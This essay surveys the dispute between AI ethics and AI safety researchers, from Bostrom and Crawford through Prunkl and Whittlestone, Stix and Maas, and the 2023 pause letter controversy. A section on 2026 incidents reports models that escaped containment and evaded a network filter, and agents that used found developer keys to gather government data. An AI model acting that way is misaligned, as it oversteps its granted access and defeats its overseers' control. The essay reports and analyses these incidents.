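# Bridging near-term and long-term concerns about AI: Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's proposal and its outcome

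## What did Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue, and what quarrel were they answering?

Researchers who study AI's effects on society fall into two loosely separate groups. The AI ethics community works mainly on near-term concerns, meaning problems that existing or imminent systems cause, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy. The AI safety community works mainly on long-term concerns, the less certain problems that much more advanced AI might cause, including existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who has ties to both groups, writes in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that they differ mostly in emphasis, since both want AI to turn out well for people. They have still quarrelled, sometimes bitterly, over which problems deserve attention and money.

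In January 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who each ran a research centre at the University of Cambridge, published a two-page comment arguing that the split between near-term and long-term concerns about AI was a mistake. They wanted to end a quarrel that a book had started about four years earlier.

### The exchanges of 2015 and 2016

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people may one day build machines far more intelligent than themselves, that they would struggle to control such machines, and that the machines could take over the world. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) noted with some surprise that this dense book had become a Times best-seller. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it. But in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, an admiring review, Brundage complained that people kept misdescribing what Bostrom and his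 endorsers thought.

Many people who built AI were unimpressed. Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the most quoted reply in a February 2015 interview, now available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. It may become a pressing problem one day, after people have settled there, but nobody can do anything productive about it now. Ng saw no path from the software of the day to anything malign, thought human-level AI would need quite different algorithms, and put the danger hundreds or perhaps thousands of years off. He worried more that machines would displace workers faster than industrialisation had. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that Ng was still making the Mars comparison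 at a conference a year later.

Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, made a different complaint in a June 2016 *New York Times* op-ed, *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*. Crawford wrote that warnings from people like Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, and called them "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Crawford's examples were sexism and racism in the algorithms that sort people at work, in advertising and in the courts. Crawford and Calo (2016) repeated the charge that October in a *Nature* article, *There is a blind spot in AI research*.

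Ng and Crawford both wanted people to talk about present-day AI, but their objections need different answers. Ng thought work on advanced AI was useless for now. Crawford thought the fuss about it was harmful, because it drew attention away from people whom software was already hurting (the distraction argument). Showing that useful safety work can start today would refute Ng without answering Crawford. If anything, it would strengthen Crawford's objection, since promising work attracts more money.

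The same dispute came up at four White House meetings on AI in the summer of 2016. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, watched them all. Conn (2016) recalled in *Transcript* that speaker after speaker insisted on discussing only short-term issues, but then described research on control, transparency and bias, which Conn thought would matter just as much for advanced systems.

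The distraction argument also depends on the two kinds of work drawing on one pool of resources. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, Krakovna (2018) considered media attention, money and talent. She largely conceded the point about media attention, because coverage of advanced AI had been so alarmist that she would have been happy to see the press drop superintelligence altogether. She disagreed about money, arguing that donors such as Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-maker, gave because they cared about advanced AI and would probably not have paid for work unrelated to it. She also argued that the safety field was still tiny and drew people with different motives from those who work on algorithmic bias. This is a reasonable picture of early 2018, though Krakovna gave no figures, and the Future of Life Institute, which published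 the piece, was itself funding safety research.

### Baum's attempt at peace

Seth Baum, who directed the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, had been trying to reconcile the two sides since at least October 2016, when Baum (2016) sketched the idea in a column for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The full version is Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, which first came out online in 2017. Baum calls the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". Presentists hold that attention should go to existing and near-term AI; futurists hold that it should go to the potential for radically transformative AI. (Some people hold both views, as Baum admits.)

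The most useful part of the paper is Baum's account of why people take one side or the other. He finds two separate routes to futurism. Some researchers want to build a general intelligence, which was the field's original goal, and will put up with years of work that has no practical use. Others start from ethics. If all lives count equally, future lives count too, and there could be vastly more of them than there are lives today. People who reason this way look for whatever could change the course of civilisation, and take even a small chance of it seriously. They weigh advanced AI against nuclear war and global warming when deciding what deserves their attention, and leave near-term AI out of the comparison.

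Presentism grew out of the failure of early predictions of human-level AI. Funding and interest dried up, and most researchers retreated to narrow systems that they could build and test. They came to see grand forecasts as a threat to their respectability and a cause of further cycles of hype and disappointment. Many of them also think that social consequences are somebody else's job. Those who do take an interest in society focus on existing systems, and politicians and the public are receptive because they mostly think about the near term too.

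So each faction contains people who care what AI does to society and people who don't. Baum proposes dividing the field by that difference instead. "Societalists" think people should develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists" think they should develop it for its own sake. Under this division, Crawford and Bostrom are on the same side. Baum rewrites Crawford's op-ed to say that triumphalism about AI as a scientific achievement distracts people from problems that include both discrimination and the existential threat.

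He then gives the enlarged societalist faction three things to do.

- **Social norms.** Make it normal for AI researchers to aim at social benefit. Baum would begin with near-term issues, since those are easier to sell. If the norm lasts, the people who hold it will turn to advanced AI as it draws near, and some will start thinking about future generations sooner than that.
- **Technical research.** Work on problems that arise at every level of capability. Baum's 2016 column pairs a drone that must kill terrorists without killing civilians with a superintelligence that must trade stocks without attacking anybody. Both are cases of a machine causing harm on the way to some other goal.
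- **Policy.** Get AI experts into government and lawyers used to AI, set up lasting institutions, and write rules in general enough terms to survive changes in the technology.

The technical item has the best support. Baum takes it from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that Dario Amodei wrote with Chris Olah and others, and which Amodei discussed with Baum in Conn's recording. Amodei describes three kinds of failure in learning systems. The designers may have given the system the wrong objective, as when a robot told only to move a box knocks over the vase in its path. They may have the right objective but be unable to check it often enough, because a cleaning robot can't ask the owner about every object it finds. Or the system may do damage while it is still learning. Amodei came to these questions through ordinary failures, including speech recognisers that worked well for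 unaccented Americans and terribly for everyone else, and a Google photo classifier that labelled people of colour as gorillas. Here, at least, the two communities were looking at the same faults, though an AI ethics researcher would classify both as discrimination, while Amodei saw the kind of unpredictable failure he wanted to prevent in more powerful systems.

The norms item is less convincing as a way to reconcile the two sides. Baum says that both sides win, and both might gain supporters. But the plan expects some presentists to adopt the futurists' ethics once they begin reflecting, which a presentist could fairly call recruitment. Baum also leaves the original question open. He accepts that societalists will keep disagreeing about which effects to work on and calls this normal ethical and political debate, but most of Crawford's op-ed was about that disagreement.

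### The comment of January 2019

Cave was executive director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where, according to Loughborough University's *Dr Stephen Cave*, he oversaw five programmes on AI "in the short and long term". Armstrong (2017), in *AI*, reported in an interview with Cave that the centre had opened in October 2016 as a collaboration between Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial and Berkeley, with a ten-year grant of £10 million. Ó hÉigeartaigh was executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose name associates it with the long-term side. The editors of *Nature Machine Intelligence* invited the two to write for the journal, and *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* appeared in its first issue. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk said in its announcement that debate about AI's impacts often splits into two camps, that this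 is a mistake, and that the connections between the two perspectives deserve more attention.

Later writers preserve some of the wording. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, quote Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh on near-term challenges as "immediate or imminent", with "fairly clear players and parameters", and on longer-term concerns and opportunities as "less certain". They also quote a phrase about "two seemingly separate communities of researchers and technologists". The word "seemingly" matters there. And Baum (2020), in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, points out that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh listed wide-scale loss of jobs among the long-term issues, separately from superintelligence. Ng had named the job market as the thing to worry about *instead of* far-off AI, so the border between the camps was already hard to draw. (Prunkl and Whittlestone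 went on to argue that "near" and "long" blend four different disagreements.)

The comment's central claim is that the two perspectives are connected. Häggström cites it for stressing grey areas and continuities between the fields. *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* lists it among several attempts to bridge the divide, which share the theme that the same practical steps often serve both near-term and long-term AI. Such connections could give each camp a reason to care about the other's concerns, since today's research and policies may shape what happens later, and thinking about the long term may help people focused on the present anticipate problems.

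Unlike Baum's call to regroup around a shared value, an appeal to connections lets each camp take an interest in the other's work while keeping its own values. That makes it easier to accept, since a person who cares only about the far future and a person who cares only about today's defendants could both agree to it. But the argument then depends entirely on how strong the connections are.

### How strong are the connections?

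The argument can persuade the AI safety community only if choices made now will last. Some probably will. In a 2020 paper, Baum argues that institutions can endure. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council still reflect the outcome of the Second World War, and the international climate panel that governments set up in 1988 is still at work. A body that governments create for today's AI could likewise still exist when much more capable systems arrive. Baum finds less evidence that other kinds of choices will last. He thinks it is unclear whether AI developers will learn to cooperate, and that companies may well act against the public interest when doing so is profitable, which casts doubt on his earlier hope that good professional norms would last.

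How long a choice has to last depends on when advanced AI arrives, and estimates have shortened a lot since Ng spoke of hundreds of years. Häggström reports that forecasts were still in decades as late as 2021 but often in single-digit years by 2024. Baum had argued that a shorter wait probably means more continuity, so the shorter forecasts support Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's case. They support it less for slow changes, such as changing what a profession thinks its job is.

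Methods have to carry over too, and a shared description of the problem doesn't guarantee that they will. The drone and the stock-trading superintelligence both cause unwanted side effects, but the remedy for the drone might be better recognition of civilians, which wouldn't help with the superintelligence. Amodei bet that general lessons about how learning systems fail would transfer, which is a good bet as long as engineers keep building AI in roughly the same way. If they switch to a very different approach, some of today's techniques will become obsolete. Baum's 2020 paper doesn't resolve this, because he says he lacks the computer science background and leaves the section on techniques as a placeholder.

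In a 2018 talk, reproduced in Effective Altruism's *How sure are we about this AI stuff* (2018), Ben Garfinkel argued that long-term importance isn't enough to give people a reason to act. They also need leverage, meaning an outcome that could go either way and will probably last once settled.

Even if all of that holds, near-term and long-term concerns may differ greatly in scale, and Baum's 2018 paper contains the hardest case. Crawford had written about software that American courts used to assess offenders and that led to harsher sentences for African-Americans. Baum agrees that this seems important, but says that present cases of racial bias may have little effect on the long-term future, especially compared with an AI that could transform the world. He says the same of most if not all other near-term issues. He notes the irony that the principle that makes racial bias wrong, that everyone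 counts equally, also leads some futurists to pass over it in favour of the far larger number of people yet to be born.

A futurist can therefore agree that near-term and long-term issues are connected and change nothing. Yes, fixing the sentencing software might build expertise and precedents that help later on. But the futurist will compare that indirect benefit with what the same year of work would achieve if it went directly into controlling advanced AI, and will switch only if the indirect route wins. Showing that a connection exists doesn't show that it wins. (Backing one policy for different reasons, as *Bridging the Gap* (2021) proposes, asks for less than this.)

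One reply is that Baum may have picked his example too quickly. The unsigned Cambridge essay *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, from the university's Trust & Technology Initiative, suggests that algorithmic bias, unemployment and the concentration of power in technology companies could together entrench discrimination and lock in far more extreme inequality. If so, biased software is a long-term problem in its own right. But the essay offers this only as a possibility, and a futurist would want to know why later generations couldn't undo the damage.

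The argument runs into a similar difficulty with the AI ethics community, which does need foresight. The Cambridge essay notes that near-term work tends to be reactive. Algorithmic bias and data privacy were widely recognised as serious problems only after well-publicised failures, such as racial bias in parole ratings. By the time a harm is obvious, it may be too late to change the technology. But according to the essay, the AI safety community's concerns about human-level AI are too abstract, and depend too much on broad assumptions, to guide decisions about AI today. It recommends looking five to fifteen years ahead, a range in which current research trends can still inform forecasts and people can still change course. An AI ethics researcher could use such forecasts, whereas a scenario in which human-level AI arrives suddenly gives very little help to an official who has to decide this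 year whether a court should buy parole-rating software.

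## Is time what really divides the two camps?

Time only partly divides the two camps, according to a February 2020 paper by Carina Prunkl, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Jess Whittlestone, of the Cambridge centre that Cave directed. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had tried to connect near-term concerns with long-term ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone doubted the labels because different authors mean different things by them, and some change the meaning partway through a single definition.

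### Two words, four dimensions

Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four questions that the labels run together:

- capabilities: does the issue come from today's AI systems or from much more advanced ones?
- impacts: do the effects on society come at once or much further in the future?
- certainty: do people understand the effects fairly well, or are they speculating?
- extremity: does the researcher care about effects of every size, or give priority to the very large ones?

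Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are each a spectrum. The first two concern time, but one can be near-term while the other is long-term, since a crude system can have lasting effects. Certainty and extremity aren't about time. Prunkl and Whittlestone treat them as reasons why a researcher picks one problem over another.

They then sort other people's definitions by dimension, and few fit only one. In a 2017 career guide, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by their impacts, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by AI's capabilities, as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced. Because this definition mixes dimensions, a harm that today's software will first cause in fifteen years is neither near-term nor long-term. Online disinformation is both, since society is already struggling with it and better AI could make it much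 worse.

The 2019 comment has a similar problem. Prunkl and Whittlestone classify its phrase "fairly clear players and parameters" under certainty alone, but "longer-term concerns and opportunities that are less certain" under both impacts and certainty, because the second phrase describes both how far off the concerns are and how uncertain they are.

Baum's definitions of presentists and futurists are more consistent, since both refer to capabilities. But in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, published in the journal *Information* in May 2020, Baum identifies six dimensions and deliberately uses different ones to define near-term and long-term AI. Near-term AI is whatever engineers can build without a research breakthrough, and long-term AI is whatever has at least human-level general intelligence. He acknowledges that the terms therefore don't correspond neatly to dates.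 For example, the American B-52H bomber is due to fly into the 2050s, and if the air force gave it today's algorithms and never updated them, they would still count as near-term AI thirty years later.

### Placing four issues

The table puts four issues roughly where a researcher in 2020 might have placed them. The Cambridge essay from the Trust & Technology Initiative mentions versions of all four.

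| Issue | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased parole score | Existing systems | Immediate | High, since reporters had documented cases | Grave for the prisoner, limited in scale |
| Inequality that today's systems entrench for generations | Existing systems | Decades or longer | Mixed: the bias is known, its persistence is a guess | Large |
| AI damage to democracy | Existing language models and somewhat better ones | From now to decades ahead | Middling | Large |
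| Loss of control over advanced AI | Far beyond existing systems | Probably distant, possibly permanent | Low | Up to human extinction |

The parole score and loss of control differ in every column, so the two-way split works well for anyone who argues from those two examples. Entrenched inequality is harder to classify. It can come from the same software as the parole score, so a futurist may dismiss it as near-term, while a presentist focused on correcting the score may never ask whether the damage will continue after the score is fixed.

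The threat to democracy is hard to place for a different reason. The fear described in the essay is that language models will run fake online personas until people can no longer tell what is true. That doesn't require human-level AI, and in 2020 it hadn't happened on a large scale, so neither camp had an obvious reason to take it up.

Prunkl and Whittlestone plot research groups on the first two dimensions. They put the AI Now Institute, whose 2018 report Crawford co-wrote, in the corner for current systems and immediate effects. Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI works mostly on the long-term effects of systems at every level of capability. Prunkl and Whittlestone place themselves among people who study how fairly near-term systems could have medium- and long-term effects, such as entrenched inequality and damage to democracy. They say they chose this area mainly because others had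 neglected it.

But the impacts dimension is also ambiguous, because "long-term" could mean two generations or a million years. Someone who works on existential risk might agree that biased software could worsen inequality for fifty years and still consider that a short-lived problem. Calling the dimension a spectrum doesn't help much until someone puts numbers on it.

### Etzioni's survey

Prunkl and Whittlestone's main example of a misunderstanding is a 2016 dispute. That September, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, wrote an article for *MIT Technology Review* under a headline saying that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. His evidence was a one-question survey of fellows of AAAI, a scholarly society for AI researchers. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the society asked 193 fellows when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence"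 in Bostrom's sense of the word. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni called anything past 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and took the result to refute Bostrom.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, replied to Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review. They pointed out that Bostrom's book expressly doesn't assume that a breakthrough is near, and that Bostrom thought expert surveys gave too little weight to late dates. Russell, one of the best-known people worried about AI, had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, so Etzioni's inference wrongly counted him as a sceptic. Etzioni's survey hadn't asked about danger, but Bostrom's had, and more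 than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni's reasoning would also justify ignoring the catastrophic risks of climate change.

In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He repeated that his article offered unique data, but didn't address the point that Bostrom's case never depended on the date.

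Prunkl and Whittlestone conclude that the two men really disagreed about how important and how tractable it was to work on these risks now, and that talk of two camps may lead people to guess wrongly at each other's views. Etzioni certainly misread Bostrom, but it is less clear that the labels had much to do with it, since he could have made the same mistake without ever hearing of two camps. His survey figures are still relevant to the real disagreement, because if superintelligence is more than 25 years away, work on it today may be premature, as Ng had argued. But to reach that conclusion, Etzioni also needed to show that early work achieves little, and he couldn't do that with a survey about dates.

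### The disagreements underneath

Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that the main cause of the divide is a tension between certainty and extremity. Ng and Crawford objected that worries about advanced AI were too speculative. The Open Philanthropy Project, by contrast, said that other things being equal it was more interested in developments that would affect more people more deeply. The largest possible harms tend to be the ones people know least about, so a researcher who wants both solid evidence and enormous stakes will usually have to compromise on one of them.

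Some disagreements are moral, such as whether we owe more to people alive today than to those who will live later, and whether to put the worst-off first. Prunkl and Whittlestone say that someone who puts the worst-off first is likely to work on fairness and social justice, whatever their views on certainty and extremity. That seems too quick, because such a person might also count future people and fear a catastrophe that leaves many of them as badly off as anyone today. The same principle could then lead to work on existential risk.

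Other disagreements are factual. People disagree about how fast AI will improve, whether it will improve in jumps, how much damage the loss of privacy will do over the long run, how likely advanced AI is to threaten human survival, and whether anybody can usefully forecast or influence such things. Wanting to solve today's problems first is reasonable for someone who expects slow progress, but not for someone who expects a sudden jump.

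The paper ends with three recommendations. Researchers should specify what they mean by "near-term" or "long-term", especially whether they are referring to effects or capabilities. They should also state the assumptions behind their priorities. Dafoe did this when he opened a 2018 research agenda by saying that it focused on extreme risks, though Prunkl and Whittlestone would have liked him to explain more of his reasoning. Finally, researchers should try to learn why others chose different priorities, with conferences and journals providing a place to debate them.

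### Five to fifteen years ahead

A two-way split also makes it easy to forget the years in between. The Trust & Technology Initiative essay uses the Collingridge dilemma to argue for looking five to fifteen years ahead. The dilemma is that people can't easily foresee a technology's effects early in its development, and once the effects are obvious it is often too late to change them. Work on human-level AI faces the first problem, and work on present harms faces the second. The essay suggests that the years in between may be a "sweet spot" that avoids both. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest a similar range of five to ten years, and propose asking what whole sectors might look like by then if current trends continue.

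The middle period, when AI transforms society but humans still mostly control it, is hard to study. Parson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, explains that people who work on immediate effects can observe what has already happened, while people who work on superintelligence can stipulate what the machine is able to do and reason from there. Neither method works well for the middle period. Parson proposes studying what the people who make decisions about AI want, what they know and how they react to one another. The Cambridge essay adds that existing ways of exploring the future draw on either deep technical expertise or a wide range of participants, and that none is well suited to combining them.

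Baum's *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* goes further and proposes a "medium-term AI hypothesis", that an intermediate period matters from both the presentist and the futurist point of view. Autonomous weapons are a good candidate for an issue that concerns both groups. Presentists want to know whether a weapon can tell soldiers from civilians, which medium-term systems might manage, and futurists fear that the same weapons will feed an arms race towards advanced AI. But Baum also recognises that the period could be a "dead zone", too unclear for presentists and too minor for futurists. He found some support for the hypothesis and some unclear cases. He didn't ask any presentists or futurists what they thought, which is the test that matters if the aim is to bring them together.

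### The scheme after the incidents of 2026

Baum warned that what counts as near-term or long-term would change over time. In late September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the decision to an incident on 20 September, when a research model that was meant to stay offline got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

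This was the company's second halt in three months, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The earlier one followed a July episode, described in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, another AI company. In October, OpenAI said it would no longer let frontier models reach the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards that start with containing models in isolated test environments during research and go on to close monitoring once the company uses a model internally.

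"Loss of control over advanced AI" now covers two different levels of capability. Systems that companies already run can get past the limits their developers set, while a machine that nobody could ever stop does not yet exist.

Certainty has changed the most. In 2015 Ng objected that nobody could do anything productive about the problem, but engineers now have particular failures to study and fix. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Its stated aspiration is for these to approach the evidence-based "safety cases" of other safety-critical industries, though it doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Ten years earlier, Dafoe and Russell had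 also drawn a comparison with nuclear power, likening people who worry about AI to nuclear engineers who analyse meltdowns.

The known impacts have been immediate and fairly mild. Over the summer, other OpenAI agents used developer keys they had found to collect government data, and reposted material from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Condon reports that none of it appeared to be secret. An AI ethics researcher could reasonably treat these incidents as data-protection cases, and an AI safety researcher as failures of control.

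The disagreement about how extreme the harms from AI could be has hardly changed. Someone who considers human extinction by AI a fantasy can accept every one of these reports, because a model that contacts a chatbot against its developers' wishes is far less capable than one that overpowers humanity. Inferring the second from the first still requires an argument about what more capable systems would do.

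The middle period has also shrunk. Five to fifteen years from 2020 is 2025 to 2035, and many forecasters now expect human-level AI within that window. By Baum's reasoning, a shorter middle period makes a dead zone less likely, but it also leaves less time to act on any forecast.

Clearer terms help with factual disputes, and would have shortened the Etzioni affair, but they can't settle moral ones. Two researchers could fill in the table identically and still choose different work, one because prisoners need help today and the other because far more people will live later. Clarity might even make their disagreement worse, since neither could still hope that the other had simply misunderstood. Prunkl and Whittlestone hope for less hostility and more collaboration among people who continue to differ.

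New facts can still make a moral disagreement matter less. When most of Etzioni's respondents put superintelligence more than 25 years away or ruled it out, concern for future generations was one of the main reasons to work on it. If it could arrive within ten years, most of the people at risk are already alive, so someone who cares only about the living has reason to worry too. That person would have to believe the danger is real, and might still put the prisoner with the biased score first.

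## Can the camps work together without agreeing, and why do some refuse?

In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas took up Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's call to bridge the divide. Their paper, *Bridging the Gap*, proposed a way for the two camps to cooperate without first agreeing on what matters most. In 2023 two public letters about advanced AI greatly intensified the dispute, and several prominent critics rejected any alliance.

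### Same rule, different reasons

Stix and Maas took their main idea, the incompletely theorized agreement, from constitutional law. It is an agreement on a concrete policy among people who do not agree on the reasons for it. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries adopted without a common theory of why people have rights.

Stix and Maas set two conditions for an agreement that leaves the parties' reasons unsettled. The disagreement about reasons must seem impossible to resolve, at least in the time available, and the parties must share an urgent practical problem. They believed AI policy met both conditions, but admitted that others might disagree. They feared that the chance to shape policy would shrink as companies and governments settled into their positions, and that politicians who saw experts quarrelling would treat them as rival interest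 groups.

Stix and Maas draw their evidence from three older technologies. In nanotechnology, a public dispute in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left people with a caricature of the field, and Stix and Maas suspect that it reduced researchers' political influence. Biologists working on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, did better when they met at Asilomar in 1975 and set common standards. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s stuck to a few concrete goals, won over officials and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty. These cases suggest that experts have more influence when they are united. They are less informative about whether experts who disagree about fundamentals can unite, since the biologists at Asilomar were at least worried about the same experiments.

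Stix and Maas name four areas where they expect agreements of this kind to work: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military uses of AI, protecting public debate from disinformation, and protecting citizens from hidden manipulation.

In the last of these areas, for example, a parliament might consider a law that bars governments and companies from using secret profiling to steer people's behaviour and requires them to disclose who controls such systems. An AI ethics researcher could support it because firms already use personal data to nudge people without their knowledge. An AI safety researcher could support it because a regime with much better tools of the same kind might keep its values in force indefinitely, a danger known as value lock-in. Neither would have to persuade the other or say when human-level AI will arrive.

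But suppose a minister offers to exempt all but the most powerful systems. The safety researcher might accept, and the ethics researcher would lose nearly everything. Stix and Maas admit that the agreements they propose can be brittle in this way, because people who have never compared their reasons don't know which issues will divide them. They also admit that a quick deal could cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy, so they regard such deals as a stopgap. The two sides might also agree only on something vague, such as that developers should ensure responsible AI development, which commits nobody to anything specific, unlike a certification scheme with named safety tests. Stix and Maas consider such an agreement the worst of both worlds, since it hides the disagreement and doesn't change any policy.

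### The letter and the statement of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI lab to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't act quickly (Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). Over 30,000 people signed it, according to *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023).

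That May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. As Goudarzi (2023) reported, the signatories wanted the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton, often called a godfather of AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The March letter came close to testing Stix and Maas's idea. It cited *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four replied with their own statement. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves. Despite agreeing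 on these policies, they rejected the letter because they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the recommendations.

*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on the website of DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded, argues that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations" and that regulators should therefore concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

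The May statement drew similar replies, and Sætra and Danaher's *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023) collects some of them. Ryan Calo, who had made the distraction argument with Crawford in 2016, wrote that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by accelerating inequality and corrupting information. Joanna Bryson thought the signatories were trying to slow or misdirect the European Union's upcoming AI Act. Other people concerned with present harms were more accommodating. According to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, Alondra Nelson, who had recently left the Biden administration, cited a policy group's view that present harms and uncertain future risks both need urgent attention.

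### "Not natural allies"

Bender has opposed an alliance outright. Sætra and Danaher quote a post in which she called people worried about existential risk "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms, because they were powerful latecomers who overlooked earlier critics' work.

She and Alex Hanna, research director at Gebru's institute, made the case more fully in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list harms including wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. They argue that AI companies hint at "theoretical apocalyptic threats" while making toothless voluntary commitments to governments, and publish pseudoscientific reports that lead regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They accuse the companies of causing the distraction on purpose, which goes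 further than Crawford's original charge.

The critics also think that talk of runaway machines excuses the people responsible for AI. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, a podcast episode, Bender and Hanna (2026) discuss a panel on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted. Their guest Maréchal, who works on technology policy, points out that everyone who debates nuclear weapons understands that people, not the bombs, decide how many to build and whether to use them. She says people who fear a rogue AI attribute all the agency to an imagined machine and overlook those who build, deploy and profit from it.

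If Maréchal is right, Stix and Maas left out a drawback of such alliances. The ethics side might win its law against secret profiling, but campaigning for it alongside people who warn of runaway AI might also help spread a story in which no company is to blame. Maréchal thinks the case for these alliances rests on the fallacy that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. She adds that effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can and often prioritize existential risk, are spending heavily on congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks, which gives people in Washington a motive to believe the fallacy.

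Part of this case is weaker now than when it was made. Hanna and Bender likened language models to Magic 8 Balls and called machines that go rogue a fantasy. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the picture of AI as autocomplete was perhaps defensible in 2023 but no longer is. In 2026, OpenAI models got past their developers' restrictions, which supports that claim. The argument about blame doesn't depend on the autocomplete picture, though. OpenAI chose to run those models, and the shutdown that failed was also OpenAI's, so an AI safety researcher has as much reason as Maréchal to ask who is responsible.

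Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to what they think the other side wants. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping outlooks: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism, cosmism, effective altruism and longtermism (which gives great weight to the far future). In a paper presented in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they connect eugenics with the values behind much of the drive to build human-level AI. Axbom (2023) quotes an earlier reply to the pause letter, in which Gebru and her co-authors wrote that the Future of Life Institute broadly shares a vision of enhanced "posthumans", space colonies and trillions of digital people.

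If so, the people racing to build advanced AI and many of those warning about it share a goal but disagree about how to reach it safely. A critic who thinks the goal itself is dreadful gains little from a safer way of reaching it. Such a critic also has grounds to distrust an agreement that leaves out people's reasons, because those reasons are the best guide to what they will ask for next. The futurists in Baum's 2018 paper, who set racial bias aside, give that distrust some support.

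In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan replies by questioning whether the label is informative. Bristow and colleagues report that people on the safety side find it unfair because it lumps together distinct ideas. The danger of losing control of AI also doesn't depend on who first worried about it, and someone who fears only for people alive today can worry about it without holding any of the seven outlooks. But these replies don't fully answer the objection, because whether to join a political alliance depends partly on what one's partners want. The objection remains a reason to be careful about particular organisations, though a poor one for refusing to work with everyone who fears extinction.

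Some people on the safety side are also wary of bridging, because stressing similarities can hide differences. Some comparisons are sound, such as the one between an opaque parole system, where nobody can see exactly which features it relies on, and an opaque superintelligence, whose goals might be just as hard to see. But it is a stretch to claim that society needs a universal basic income because automation will lead to superintelligent robots with the wrong goals, and readers who notice the gap in that reasoning may stop listening. Worse, people who come to see long-term problems as larger versions of near-term ones may neglect the long-term problems that have no present-day counterpart. An incompletely theorized agreement avoids forced comparisons, since nobody has to claim that the problems are alike, but it can't help with a problem that only one side recognises.

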